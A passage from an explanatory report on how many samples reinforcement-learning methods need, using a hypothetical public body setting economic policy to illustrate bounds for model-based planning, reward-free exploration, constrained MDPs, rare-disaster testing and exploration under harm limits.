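Agarwal and colleagues then showed that counting transitions and planning in the resulting model also gives the third power, for tolerances up to 1/√(1−γ), or 3.2. The 2013 results already concerned a version of this simple method, so much of the apparent waste came from the proofs. Their theorem also lets the body use any accurate planning algorithm. If the planner's policy falls short of the model's best policy, the loss can increase by as much as 90 times the shortfall. The body should therefore solve the model to within about 0.0005, which takes computing time but no extra data.

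All these proofs apply only above a minimum amount of data. For Agarwal and colleagues, the minimum was about 1/(1−γ)² samples per state-action pair, or 100 when γ = 0.9. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) lowered it to about 1/(1−γ), or 10. With fewer samples than that, no method can guarantee a policy better than a random guess in the hardest worlds.

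Near-ties between actions make small samples difficult to handle. If two actions look almost equally good in the model, one more observation can reverse the choice, which makes it hard to analyse how the policy depends on the data. Li and colleagues add a tiny random amount to each reward before planning, about 5 × 10⁻²² for the public body, ignoring constant factors. This separates the policies enough for the proof. In a second version, the planner goes through the actions in a fixed order and takes the first one whose estimated value is within a tiny random margin of the best.

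The result matters most to an organization whose data are already fixed. Solving the formula for the tolerance gives the smallest value that N samples per pair can support, √(1/((1−γ)³N)), ignoring constants and logarithms. At γ = 0.9, this tolerance is 1 with 1,000 samples per pair and 3.2 with 100. With 10 samples it is 10, which is as wide as the whole range of value.

### Why half the tolerance takes four times the data

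Suppose action A brings welfare of 0.8 every year forever, so it is worth 8. Action B brings 1 a year but carries an annual risk of permanent collapse, after which welfare is 0. If the risk is 3.70%, B is worth 1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0370) = 7.5 and A is better. If the risk is 1.96%, B is worth 8.5 and B is better. The wrong choice loses 0.5 in either world, which is the entire tolerance, and with a slightly wider gap between the two worlds it would break the guarantee. The body therefore has to find out which world it is in. (Choosing between A and B at random would reduce the loss, but it would change only the constant in what follows.)

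Each trial of B ends in collapse or no collapse. In 100 trials, the body should expect 3.7 collapses in the first world and 2.0 in the second, but random variation of one or two either way makes the two worlds hard to tell apart. In 1,000 trials, it should expect 37 or 20. If it concludes that the risk is high whenever it sees 28 or more collapses, it will be wrong about 5% of the time.

The gap between the two expected counts grows in proportion to the number of trials, while random variation grows with the square root of that number. If the body halves its tolerance to 0.25, it has to distinguish a 3.23% risk from a 2.36% risk. That gap is half as wide, so the same confidence takes about 4,000 trials. A better algorithm would not reduce this number, because with fewer trials the results in the two worlds would be too similar to tell apart with that confidence.

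The same example explains the cube of the horizon. In the hardest worlds the annual risk is of the order of 1−γ, so that a collapse is likely within the effective horizon but far from certain in any year. A change of α in that risk changes the value by about α/(1−γ)². To detect a difference of ε in value, the body must detect a difference of about ε(1−γ)² in risk. That takes roughly risk/α² trials, and

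(1−γ) / (ε²(1−γ)⁴) = 1/((1−γ)³ε²).

Azar and colleagues build their lower bound from many separate copies of such a state. Samples from one copy give no information about another, so the number of samples needed grows with the number of pairs. All the answers must also be right at once, which adds a logarithmic factor. If each of the 1,000 states offered its own choice between A and B, with its own unknown risk, the body would need about 5,000 trials of B in each state to have 95% confidence in all its choices. Azar and colleagues' bound applies to estimates of action values, and Sidford and colleagues later gave one for policies.

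Researchers describe the upper and lower bounds as matching because both grow in the same way with S, A, ε and the horizon, but their actual values are far apart. With the constants that Azar and colleagues give, about 4.0 million samples per pair are enough to estimate every action value to within 0.5. Their lower bound, with its own constants, comes to about 39,000 samples for all pairs together, or four per pair, which is a million times smaller. The example with A and B shows that four per pair is far too few for some worlds, but it does not establish how many are needed.

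The unspecified c is therefore a practical problem. A body could use the explicit result for action values and act greedily on the estimates, but it would then need each value to within 0.025, which would raise the count to 1.6 billion samples per pair. The direct route needs 46 million and has no unknown constants. A body that had to defend an exact figure today might have to use the direct route, even though the theorem by Agarwal and colleagues shows that the true requirement grows much more slowly with the number of states.

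Even the most favourable figure is far more than history provides. A country supplies one observation a year, for whichever pair it happens to be in. Two hundred countries over 75 years would supply 15,000 observations if the same p applied to all of them, while the formula gives 40 million before constants and logarithms.

### What each parameter costs

The table shows how the sample count changes from the main text's starting values of γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. The per-pair factors for δ, S and A come from the logarithm in the theorem by Agarwal and colleagues. The other rows omit small changes in that logarithm.

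| Change | Samples per pair | Samples in total |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the tolerance, from 0.5 to 0.25 | ×4 | ×4 |
| Reduce δ from 0.05 to 0.005 | ×1.16 | ×1.16 |
| Double the number of states, or of actions | ×1.05 | ×2.1 |
| Double the horizon (γ = 0.95) and keep the tolerance at 0.5 | ×8 | ×8 |
| Double the horizon and raise the tolerance to 1, still 5% of the range | ×2 | ×2 |

The last two rows differ because a longer horizon widens the range of total value. If the tolerance is a fixed share κ of that range, then ε = κ/(1−γ) and the count becomes 1/((1−γ)κ²), which grows only in proportion to the horizon. At γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 5% of the range takes 40,000 samples per pair, while an absolute tolerance of 0.5 takes 4 million. Someone who quotes a sample count without stating the kind of tolerance can be off by a factor of 100.

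Growth in proportion to the horizon is also the slowest possible when the tolerance is a share of the range. A planner over H steps needs at least about H samples, and *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) proves that the number of batches of H samples need not grow with H. However, the number of batches its method needs grows with S⁶A⁴/κ³, which is about 8 × 10²⁵ for the public body. The public body could not collect that many samples, so the result is only of theoretical interest here.

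All the rows assume that the transition probabilities are the same every year. If p may change from one year to the next, data about this year's tax cut can't be used to predict the effects of next year's, and the body needs a separate table for each year of its term. Li and colleagues prove that this takes about H³/ε² samples for each combination of state, action and year. Over 20 years, with a tolerance of 1 on a scale of 0 to 20, that is 8,000 samples for each of 200,000 combinations, or 1.6 billion in total.

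### Settling the objective after the data

The figure of 4,000 assumes that the body fixed its welfare score before it drew the samples. The errors in p̂ cancel when the values are unrelated to them, but someone who sees the model first can choose a welfare score for which they do not cancel. Suppose the earlier model, with an L1 error of 0.11, is used with a score that gives a value of 10 to every next state whose probability it overestimates and 0 to the rest. The expected future value for that pair is then wrong by 0.55 instead of about 0.02. If the error recurs every year, the total can reach about 5. This can happen without bad faith, for example if a new government reads the model's forecasts and then rewrites the welfare score.

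*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that gathers data without any reward and must then plan well for every reward function. The learner has no sampling access, so it has to reach the states it wants to learn about by acting in episodes of H steps. For each state and step, it trains a policy with a reward only for reaching that state at that step. It then gathers its data by running these policies in random order. It can ignore a state that no policy reaches with probability above ε/(2SH²), because such a state hardly affects average value. For a 20-year term with a tolerance of 1, that threshold is about one in 800,000.

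Jin and colleagues prove that the number of episodes must grow with S²A, whereas it grows with SA when the reward is fixed in advance. Their lower bound starts from a single state in which every action leads to one of many final states with nearly equal probabilities. If the reward can assign any value to each final state, the learner needs to know the whole distribution for each action, which takes about S/ε² samples. The proof then places many such states at the ends of a branching path, and the learner must learn the distributions for all of them. One factor of S comes from the number of states an action can lead to, and the other from the number of states in which the learner must act.

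By the same reasoning, leaving the welfare score open under sampling access would raise the body's 4,000 samples per pair to something like 4 million. For a learner without sampling access, *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and Ji, 2020) gives a method that needs about SA(S + ln(1/δ))/κ² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, when p is the same every year. With κ = 5%, this is 4 billion episodes. Because ln(1/δ) is added to S rather than multiplied by it, reducing δ from 5% to one in a million raises the count by only about 1%.

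In *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, Ridel and Cohen (2026) settle the case in which p may change from year to year. They prove that the number of episodes must grow with S²AH³/ε², which matches the best method known and confirms a conjecture from 2024. In their construction, the learner can wait in the starting state, and the reward function requires it to leave in a particular year for a particular place. It finds out the year and place only after collecting the data, so it must learn every year's transitions, which adds a factor of H to the earlier lower bound. Their proof covers tolerances up to 0.2, or 1% of the range for a 20-year term. At that tolerance, the formula gives 2 × 10¹² episodes, ignoring constant factors.

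A body can avoid most of these extra samples by partly committing to a welfare score before it gathers data. For example, it could list 1,000 possible scores in advance. Under sampling access, it can then divide δ by 1,000 and apply the ordinary theorem to each score, which raises the number of samples by about 48%. Or suppose that welfare is a weighted average of five fixed indicators, such as income and health, and only the weights remain open. Rounding the weights to the nearest thousandth leaves at most about 10¹² combinations and uses up no more than a tenth of the tolerance. The natural logarithm of 10¹² is 27.6, so the number of samples roughly triples, and the body can choose the weights later without gathering new data.

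Without sampling access, the benefit of a fixed list is less certain. Ridel and Cohen also give a method for this case. The main term of its bound, SAH³/ε², lacks the extra factor of S, but the bound has a second term, S²AH⁴/ε. Over 20 years with a tolerance of 1, the main term is 8 × 10⁷ episodes and the second is 1.6 × 10¹², down from about 6 × 10²³ for the previous method. The main term dominates only for tolerances below 1/(SH), or 0.00005. At the body's tolerance, the best general method for arbitrary rewards has a smaller bound, 8 × 10¹⁰, so the list isn't proven to reduce the number of episodes needed.

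A guarantee that sets a condition on p̂ itself also needs the full model. Berdoz and Wattenhofer require a small KL divergence in every pair, and a model that is right only about expected value does not meet that condition.

### Easier worlds and narrower models

The bounds so far cover the hardest world of a given size. Many worlds are easier, partly because bad actions are often obviously bad. If action B's risk of collapse were either 16.7% or 1.96%, B would be worth either 4 or 8.5, and about 35 trials would be enough to tell the two apart as reliably as 1,000 did before.

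Another reason is low variance. If all the states that can follow an action have similar values, it matters little which of them the model predicts. In the intermediate bounds by Agarwal and colleagues, the main part of the error for each pair is proportional to the standard deviation of the next state's value. If that standard deviation is 0.5 instead of 2.4, the same accuracy takes about one twenty-third as many samples. Li and colleagues derive a similar bound for the simpler task of estimating the value of one fixed policy.

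Bounds that depend on the particular world can also be tighter when the best achievable value is small. The exploration method of Jin and colleagues uses an algorithm called EULER, whose error bound has a main term proportional to the square root of that value. This helps when the value is the small probability of reaching a remote state. For the public body, though, a second term in the bound does not shrink with the value, and bringing that term down to 1 would take about 1.6 × 10¹² episodes.

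A body cannot use such bounds to set its budget in advance, because the gaps and variances depend on the unknown p, but it can use them to decide when to stop. It would estimate the variances as the samples arrive, dividing δ among its checks, and stop early if the variances turn out to be small. A body that must collect all its data at once has to plan for the hardest world unless it has independent evidence that its own world is easier.

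If the planner needs only expected values, the body might also train its model to predict nothing else. Google DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero uses a similar model, which predicts rewards, values and promising moves but is not trained to reproduce the board. Such a model can be completely wrong about which states follow an action and still support good decisions. Suppose an action leads with equal chances to a state worth 8 or a state worth 4, and the model always predicts a third state worth 6. Its L1 error is 2, the largest possible, but its error in expected value is zero.

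Training a model to predict only value does not lower the worst-case number of samples. The lower bound by Azar and colleagues applies to every method, and a full model built by counting already matches it up to constant and logarithmic factors. A model that predicts only value can be smaller and easier to fit, which helps when there are too many states to list. In the 1,000-state example, it would lose information without any proven reduction in the samples needed.

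The model in the example has two limits that could matter a great deal to a public body. First, it is accurate for only one welfare score. If a new score made the two states worth 9 and 1, their average would be 5, which the model was not trained to predict. Second, it cannot be used to find how often the worse state occurs. If the state worth 4 is a financial crisis, the action causes a crisis half the time, but the model gives a crisis zero probability.

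## Counting the samples for limits on harm and rare disasters

A limit ξ on expected discounted harm turns the ordinary decision problem into a constrained Markov decision process, in which each year has a harm score between 0 and 1 as well as a welfare score. Suppose the public body scores a crisis year as 1 and any other year as 0. With γ = 0.9, discounted harm then lies between 0 and 10, and a limit of 1 allows a crisis in about one year in ten.

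The number of samples needed for such a limit depends on the constraint margin ζ, also called the Slater constant, which is the gap between ξ and the expected harm of the safest policy available. When ξ is 1, ζ is 1 if some policy avoids crises altogether, and 0.1 if even the safest policy leads to 0.9 discounted crisis years on average.

### Strict and relaxed limits

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) counts the samples needed for two versions of the problem under sampling access. Under relaxed feasibility, welfare may fall short by up to ε and expected harm may exceed the limit by up to ε. Under strict feasibility, welfare may fall short by the same amount, but expected harm may not exceed the limit. Both guarantees apply to averages from a given starting point, and both have some probability of failing because of unlucky data,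 so even a strictly feasible policy can lead to crises.

The method builds a model by counting and then assigns a penalty weight to harm. A planner finds the policy that maximises welfare minus the weight times harm. If that policy's harm in the model is above the limit, the method raises the weight, and otherwise it lowers it. After many rounds, it returns a lottery over all the policies it has found. The rounds take computing time but no further data.

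Relaxed feasibility takes about SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, the same as with no limit on harm. Strict feasibility takes about SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²). The table gives both for the public body, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Requirement | Accuracy needed for expected harm | Samples per pair | Samples in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm may exceed the limit by 0.5 | 0.5 | 4,000 | 40 million |
| No excess, ζ = 1 | 0.05 | 400,000 | 4 billion |
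| No excess, ζ = 0.1 | 0.005 | 40 million | 400 billion |

The relaxed version needs fewer samples, but its tolerance of 0.5, though modest for welfare, is large relative to a limit of 1. It allows 1.5 discounted crisis years, or a crisis in about 15% of years instead of 10%. If the body accepted an excess of only 0.05 and applied the theorem with that tolerance throughout, it would need 400,000 samples per pair, as many as for a strict limit with ζ = 1.

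### Where the extra factors come from

Suppose the body knows each policy's expected harm only to within Δ. To be sure of staying within a limit of 1, it has to plan with a limit of 1 − Δ, and this buffer reduces the welfare it can achieve.

A lottery shows how much. With probability Δ/ζ the body follows the safest policy, and otherwise it follows the best policy that the original limit permits. The safest policy's harm is ζ below the limit, so the lottery lowers expected harm by at least (Δ/ζ) × ζ = Δ, as required. It gives up at most the whole range of value, 1/(1−γ), with probability Δ/ζ. The loss is therefore at most Δ/((1−γ)ζ), and to keep it within ε the buffer may be no larger than

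Δ = ε(1−γ)ζ.

For the public body, this accuracy is 0.05 when ζ = 1 and 0.005 when ζ = 0.1. Substituting it for ε in the ordinary sample count, 1/((1−γ)³ε²), gives 1/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²).

A better method could not avoid needing this many samples in the hardest worlds. Vaswani and colleagues explain why with a choice between two options, adapted here to the public body. A bold policy is worth 10 and leads to 1.1 discounted crisis years. A cautious one is worth 0 and leads to 0.9. With a limit of 1, the best the body can do is choose between them with a fair coin toss, for an expected value of 5. If it overestimates the cautious policy's harm by 0.02, it has to choose that policy 56% of the time and loses 0.56 in value, which is more than its tolerance. If it underestimates the harm by 0.02, it chooses the bold policy too often and breaks the limit. With a margin of 1, where the bold policy leads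 to 2 crisis years and the cautious one to 0, the body would lose only 0.05 from the same overestimate.

Their formal lower bound has the same form as the strict upper bound, but it holds only for discount factors close enough to 1. In the construction, the decision-maker must follow a branching path to reach one of many risky states. With about 1,000 such states, the path takes 11 steps, and at γ = 0.9 rewards at the end of it have lost about two thirds of their weight. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so it is unclear whether it covers the public body's case.

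Strictness takes many samples because the policy must both stay within the limit and come close to the best policy that the limit permits. If ζ is 1, the body can plan with a limit of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.5. With 4,000 samples per pair, its harm is at most 1 and its welfare is within 0.5 of that of the best policy with harm of 0.5 or less. That policy might be much worse than the best one under a limit of 1 (by up to 5, according to the lottery argument), but the limit on harm holds. If ζ is 0.1, the body cannot plan with a limit of 0.5, because no policy can bring harm below 0.9.

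The body can also widen the margin by raising the limit. If the safest policy leads to 0.9 crisis years, raising ξ from 1 to 1.5 raises ζ from 0.1 to 0.6 and divides the strict sample count by 36. If the limit equals the safest policy's harm, ζ is zero and no number of samples is enough. The body does not need to know ζ beforehand, since Vaswani and colleagues estimate it to within a factor of two with about 1/((1−γ)³ζ²) samples per pair, or 100,000 at ζ = 0.1.

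A public body may find the lottery harder to accept than the sample count. In the example, the coin toss meets the limit on average, but half the time it selects a policy that exceeds the limit. Randomising year by year in each state can achieve the same averages without committing the country to the bold policy permanently. The body would still have to explain why it leaves decisions about crises to chance.

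### Several limits, shared features and long-run averages

Governments usually have more than one limit to meet. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, extend the primal-dual method to d limits, each with its own penalty weight. Their bound grows with d in the relaxed case and with d³ in the strict case. With five limits and a margin of 1, the public body would need 20,000 samples per state-action pair in the relaxed case and 50 million in the strict case.

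Some of this growth probably comes from the proof. The method restricts each Lagrange multiplier to a grid, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with d. The bound includes the logarithm of that number, which accounts for one factor of d. An older relaxed bound cited by Buckley and colleagues grows only with the logarithm of d, but it contains S² instead of S. For the strict case, the lottery argument suggests that the cube is too pessimistic. If one policy satisfies all five limits with a margin of ζ, mixing it in tightens all five at once, for the same loss of welfare as tightening one.

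Assuming that situations resemble one another also changes the count. In *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025) assume that rewards, harms and transition probabilities are all linear functions of k known features of each state-action pair. The sample count then no longer depends on the number of states. Their method needs about k²/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples in total for a relaxed limit and k²/((1−γ)⁶ε²ζ²) for a strict one. With 20 features, the public body's total for a relaxed limit falls from 40 million to 16 million. With more than 31 features, the bound is higher than the one for treating all 10,000 pairs separately, so at this size the assumption reduces the count little even if it is true. Liu and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the strict bound's dependence on k, ε and ζ is optimal.

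Discounting is another choice that affects the count. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, replace the discounted sum with the average per year over an unlimited future. Two other quantities then take the place of the horizon:

- B is the longest expected time, from any state and under any policy, before the country enters a group of states to which it keeps returning.
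- H is the largest difference that the starting state can make, under any policy, to total reward or total harm once the long-run average has been subtracted.

They prove upper bounds of about SA(B+H)/ε² samples for relaxed limits and SA(B+H)/(ε²ζ²) for strict ones, where ε and ζ are yearly amounts between 0 and 1. Suppose B and H are both 10 years' worth, the tolerance ε is 0.05 a year, and the safest policy is ζ = 0.1 a year inside the limit. The bounds then give the body about 8,000 samples per state-action pair for the relaxed limit and 800,000 for the strict one, a ratio of 1/ζ² = 100. The discounted bounds have the same ratio when ζ is 1 on the scale from 0 to 10. The two extra powers of the horizon in the strict discounted bound therefore come only from measuring ε and ζ as totals instead of yearly amounts.

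The upper bounds require the body to supply B and H in advance, and assume a limit on how much randomness in future value can build up under each policy. Wei and colleagues prove a matching lower bound of order SA(B+H)/(ε²ζ²), but only for methods that sample every pair equally often. For methods that choose each sample based on earlier ones, their lower bound depends on H but not B. It remains open whether the number of samples these methods need must also grow with B.

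Rare permanent disasters make both B and H large. If some policy leaves the country prosperous but with a 0.1% annual risk of permanent collapse, the expected time to collapse is 1,000 years. B and H are then each at least 1,000, and the relaxed count rises from 8,000 to 800,000 per pair. The long-run average also doesn't show how large such a risk is. It is the same for a policy with a 0.1% annual risk as for one with a 10% annual risk, because both eventually end in collapse.

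### Showing that a disaster is rare

A limit on average harm does little to control a disaster that should happen at most once in 10,000 years. At γ = 0.9, an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 adds only 0.001 to expected discounted harm. That is far less than the 0.05 margin of error in the strict method's estimate of that harm when ζ = 1, so the body has to examine the risk directly.

The simplest evidence is a run of trials without a disaster. If the true risk per trial is p, the chance that n independent trials all pass without one is (1−p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). For 95% confidence that the risk is below p, this chance must be at most 0.05, so

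n ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a risk limit of 1 in 10,000, it requires about 30,000 trials without a disaster. If one disaster occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 trials, and if two occur, to about 63,000. If 200 countries each took the same action in the same situation once a year for 75 years, they would supply 15,000 trials, half of the smallest requirement.

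The count applies separately to each action in each situation, so 10,000 state-action pairs at 30,000 trials each require 300 million trials. To have 95% confidence in all the pairs at once, the body has to divide δ by 10,000, which raises the requirement to about 122,000 trials per pair, or 1.2 billion in total. Every policy made up of these pairs then has at most a 0.2% chance of a disaster over 20 years. If the body accepts a chance of at most 1% over the same period, the yearly limit rises to 1 in 2,000 and the number of trials falls to a fifth.

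An action can also fail the test even when its risk is well below the limit. An action with a true risk of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, gets through 30,000 trials without a disaster only 22% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, an action would need a true risk of about 1 in 585,000. A body that wants to approve actions whose risk is only slightly below the limit must estimate the size of the risk, and estimating a risk of 1 in 10,000 to within 10% takes nearly 4 million trials.

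Data sufficient for good average welfare will usually contain no example of such a disaster. If a pair is sampled 4,000 times, a disaster with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 67% chance of never occurring in the samples. The data then look exactly as they would if the action were harmless, so no method of analysis can reveal the risk from them.

The body needs far fewer draws if it tests one finished policy instead of every pair. Under sampling access, it can chain single draws into whole 20-year terms. If 300 terms (6,000 draws) pass without a disaster, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the policy's chance of a disaster over a term is below 1%. This result covers only that policy and starting point, so any revision requires a new test. If the body tries 1,000 candidate policies and keeps one that passes, it must divide δ by 1,000, and each candidate then needs about 990 terms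 without a disaster.

### What prior knowledge can save

With further assumptions, the body needs far fewer trials. For example, if it sorts its 10,000 pairs into 20 groups with similar situations and assumes that every pair in a group has the same risk, it needs about 60,000 trials per group, or 1.2 million in total, a thousandth of the earlier figure. If the assumption is wrong, the trials establish a limit only on the group's average risk. A group of 500 pairs with an average risk of 1 in 10,000 could include one pair with a risk of 5%.

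Many disasters require several things to go wrong, so the body can test the stages separately. Suppose a financial collapse requires a wave of bank failures followed by a failed rescue. About 370 clean trials of each stage would show, with 95% confidence overall, that each has a probability below 1 in 100, which puts the risk of both below 1 in 10,000. The body would need about 740 trials instead of 30,000. But it must assume there is no other route to collapse, and it must test rescues in the conditions that follow a real wave of failures. If rescues work 99% of the time in calm conditions but only half the time in a real wave, the true risk could be 1 in 200, fifty times the limit.

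Near misses can serve a similar purpose. If a loss of a given size happens once in 100 years, and the chance of exceeding a loss falls with the square of its size, a loss ten times as large happens once in 10,000 years. The body can estimate the frequency of the smaller loss from a few hundred observations. But if the chance falls only in proportion to the size, the larger loss happens once in 1,000 years, and those few hundred observations may include too few large losses to show which pattern holds.

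Importance sampling estimates the risk of a rare disaster by making a dangerous shock more common in the simulator and giving each resulting disaster less weight. If a shock that always causes a disaster has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the programmer can raise it to 1 in 10 and count each disaster as a thousandth. About 1,000 runs then estimate the risk to within 20%, where ordinary simulation would need 1.1 million. But the estimate still depends on the simulator's original probability for the shock. If the real probability is ten times higher, the estimated risk is ten times too low, however many runs the programmer adds. The method therefore works best when a long record already shows how often the shock occurs, as with floods, and the unknown is how well a policy would handle it.

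### Promises with no time limit

Even after a million clean trials, a risk of 3 in a million remains possible. The body may be able to ignore such a risk over a fixed term, but not if it makes a promise about the whole future, because any constant annual risk above zero eventually leads to disaster with probability one.

The body might therefore ask only for a policy whose probability of avoiding disaster forever is within ε of the best achievable. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that no learner can guarantee even this. They consider goals written in linear temporal logic, a notation from software verification for statements such as "this always holds" or "that eventually happens". Their theorem states that a learner, even one with sampling access, can have a PAC guarantee for such a goal only if some fixed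 number of steps always settles whether the goal has been met. "No crisis in the next 20 years" satisfies this condition because the answer is known after 20 years. "No crisis ever" does not, because no finite record can confirm it, and neither does "the country eventually becomes carbon-neutral", because no finite record can refute it. A guarantee is always possible for goals that satisfy the condition.

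In their three-state illustration, the country starts in its present state and can move to permanent safety or permanent collapse. Each year, the learner chooses between two actions without knowing which is which. One brings permanent safety with probability p, the other brings permanent collapse with the same probability, and otherwise nothing changes. The chance of avoiding collapse forever is 1 if the learner always takes the right action and 0 if it always takes the wrong one.

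A single observed move out of the present state would settle the question. But the chance of observing one in N samples is at most 1 − (1−p)ᴺ, and for any N there is a p small enough to make this negligible. With 30,000 samples and p equal to 1 in 10 million, this bound is about 0.3%. If the learner observes no such move, it can only guess. No number of samples fixed in advance is therefore enough for every world, although more samples help in any particular one.

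The ordinary discounted guarantee still holds in the same example because the wrong action barely lowers discounted value. If welfare is 1 a year until collapse and 0 afterwards, a wrong choice at this p loses about 0.00001 out of 10. As collapse becomes rarer, it gets harder to detect but also reduces discounted value by less. Without a time limit, the loss doesn't shrink as detection gets harder.

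### What makes "never" learnable

Yang and colleagues sort the existing responses to this problem by what they give up. Some keep the goal and report a confidence interval for the probability of achieving it. This is honest, but in the worst case the interval runs from 0 to 1. The other responses change the goal or add assumptions about the world.

Discounting at γ = 0.9 changes the goal, because it amounts to assuming a 10% chance each year that the promise expires. The body then promises only that no disaster will come before a random date, on average about ten years away. Moving γ closer to 1 protects a longer future, but the number of samples needed grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

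A body could instead assume that every possible transition has a probability of at least, say, 1 in 10,000. About 190,000 samples per pair would then reveal all of them with 95% confidence, so the body could treat any transition missing from the data as impossible and check exactly which policies avoid disaster forever. But for a public body, this is close to assuming the conclusion, since it rules out every disaster rarer than 1 in 10,000.

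A weaker assumption is a bound on what Mateo Perez, Fabio Somenzi and Ashutosh Trivedi call the ε-recurrence time, which is roughly how long it takes until a policy's long-run behaviour has set in with probability at least 1−ε. They showed in 2023 that, given such a bound, goals without a time limit can be learned with a number of samples that grows only polynomially. In the three-state example, with ε = 0.05, the ε-recurrence time is about 3/p years. A bound of 100 years therefore implies that p is at least 3%, and 100 trials of one action are enough to identify it with 95% confidence. Such a bound may be reasonable for a machine that repeats its work every few minutes. For a country, it would mean assuming that there are no slow dangers, such as a gradual build-up of debt, and the body would need evidence from outside its data for that.

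A fixed term avoids all these assumptions, but a policy can satisfy a 20-year promise by postponing a collapse from year 15 to year 21. The body can partly fix this by also counting it as a failure if the term ends in a dangerous state, for instance with debt or reserves beyond a stated level. This goal is still learnable because the body knows at year 20 whether the country has met it. However, the body must decide in advance which states are dangerous, and it can list only the dangers it already knows.

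## When data come from records or from live decisions

Without sampling access, the public body can get data only from its own live decisions and from records of past decisions. Live decisions can show what any action does in a situation, but only once the country is in that situation. Records are available at once, but the body cannot choose which actions they contain.

### Learning from live decisions

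Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved an upper bound on the number of steps needed by a learner that moves through an unknown world and cannot restart it. In an unfamiliar state, their method, E3 ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"), takes the action it has tried least often there. Once it has tried every action in a state often enough, it treats the state as known. It plans in a model made up of the known states and one extra state with no reward, which stands for the rest of the world.

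E3 computes two policies from this model. One collects as much reward as it can inside the known states, and the other has the highest chance of leaving them. If the first is close enough to the best achievable, E3 follows it. Otherwise, E3 follows the second, which has a guaranteed minimum chance of reaching an unknown state. Suppose the first policy falls short of the best achievable by more than 0.25, half the body's tolerance. The best policy must then get at least 0.25 of its expected reward from paths that leave the known states. No path has a total reward above 10, so these paths have a probability of at least 0.25/10, or 2.5%.

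At a 2.5% success rate per attempt, a country would explore very slowly. The public body has to plan about 30 years ahead before the remaining years are worth less than 0.5. If each attempt takes 30 years, reaching one unfamiliar situation takes 1,200 years on average. E3 also needs many visits. In the original proof, the number of trials per action grows with the fourth power of the number of states, and for the public body it is about 10²³ before constants.

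*R-MAX* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) starts from a model in which every action in every state gives the highest possible reward. The learner always follows the policy that is best in its current model, so it does not choose explicitly between exploring and exploiting. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) analyses a version that keeps this optimistic value for an action until the learner has tried it m times, then switches to the observed frequencies. If the body has a well-tested action worth 8 and an untested one, R-MAX values the untested one at 10 and takes it. For the body, m is about 40 million before constants, which is close to the count for learning the whole model under sampling access, because the proof again requires every distribution to be accurate.

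The body can avoid some of these trials if it has prior knowledge about the actions. Strehl and colleagues let the user replace the optimistic value of 10 with any figure known to be at least the action's true value. If the best action in a state is worth 8 and the body can show beforehand that another is worth at most 5, R-MAX will almost certainly never try the second one. If the body had such limits for nine out of ten actions in every state, the bound on R-MAX's mistakes would fall to a tenth.

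### What an exploration guarantee counts

The learner makes real decisions while it learns, so its guarantee has to cover them. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) compares the forms such guarantees take. E3 eventually stops and outputs a policy that is within ε of the best from the state in which it stopped. With discounting, later success cannot make up for early losses, so Kearns and Singh measure value as if time began again at that point. R-MAX never stops to output a policy. With probability at least 1−δ, it is guaranteed to limit the number of steps on which its policy is more than ε worse than the best from its current state. This number of steps is called the sample complexity of exploration.

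The table gives upper bounds on the number of bad steps for the public body, ignoring constants and logarithms. One step is one year.

| Method | Bound | Bad years |
|---|---|---|
| R-MAX | S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶) | 8 × 10¹³ |
| Delayed Q-learning, which stores action values but no model | SA/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸) | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
| Auer's method of 2011 | SA/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) | 400 million |
| Lattimore and Hutter's method, if each action has at most two possible next states | SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) | 40 million |

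The last two rows come from Lattimore and Hutter's *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012). Their method considers all models consistent with the data and follows the policy that looks best in the most favourable one. They also prove a lower bound of the same order for every method. In the hardest worlds, a learner that makes live decisions must therefore expect about as many bad years as the lowest sample count under sampling access.

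Each of these bad steps is a year in which people live under a policy that is too far from the best by the guarantee's standard, and they may lose income, health or their lives as a result. Strehl and colleagues point out that the definition does not limit when the bad steps happen or how bad they are.

The count also understates irreversible harm. Suppose an untested action causes permanent collapse, after which welfare is 0 whatever anyone does. The decision to take that action counts as a bad step, as perhaps do a few of the years before it. After the collapse, the best achievable value is 0 and the learner achieves it, so no later year counts as bad. A learner whose policy is 0.6 below the best for 100 years, but who does no lasting damage, has 100 bad steps and so scores much worse.

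### Exploring within a limit on harm

A body that learns from live decisions therefore needs a separate limit on harm that holds while it is still learning. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, present a method that, with high probability, keeps expected harm below a limit ξ in every episode of exploration. For the public body, an episode could be a 20-year term. They note that no learner can do this without prior information, because it would have no information about which of its first actions are harmful. They therefore assume the learner already has a baseline policy whose expected harm is below the limit by a known margin b.

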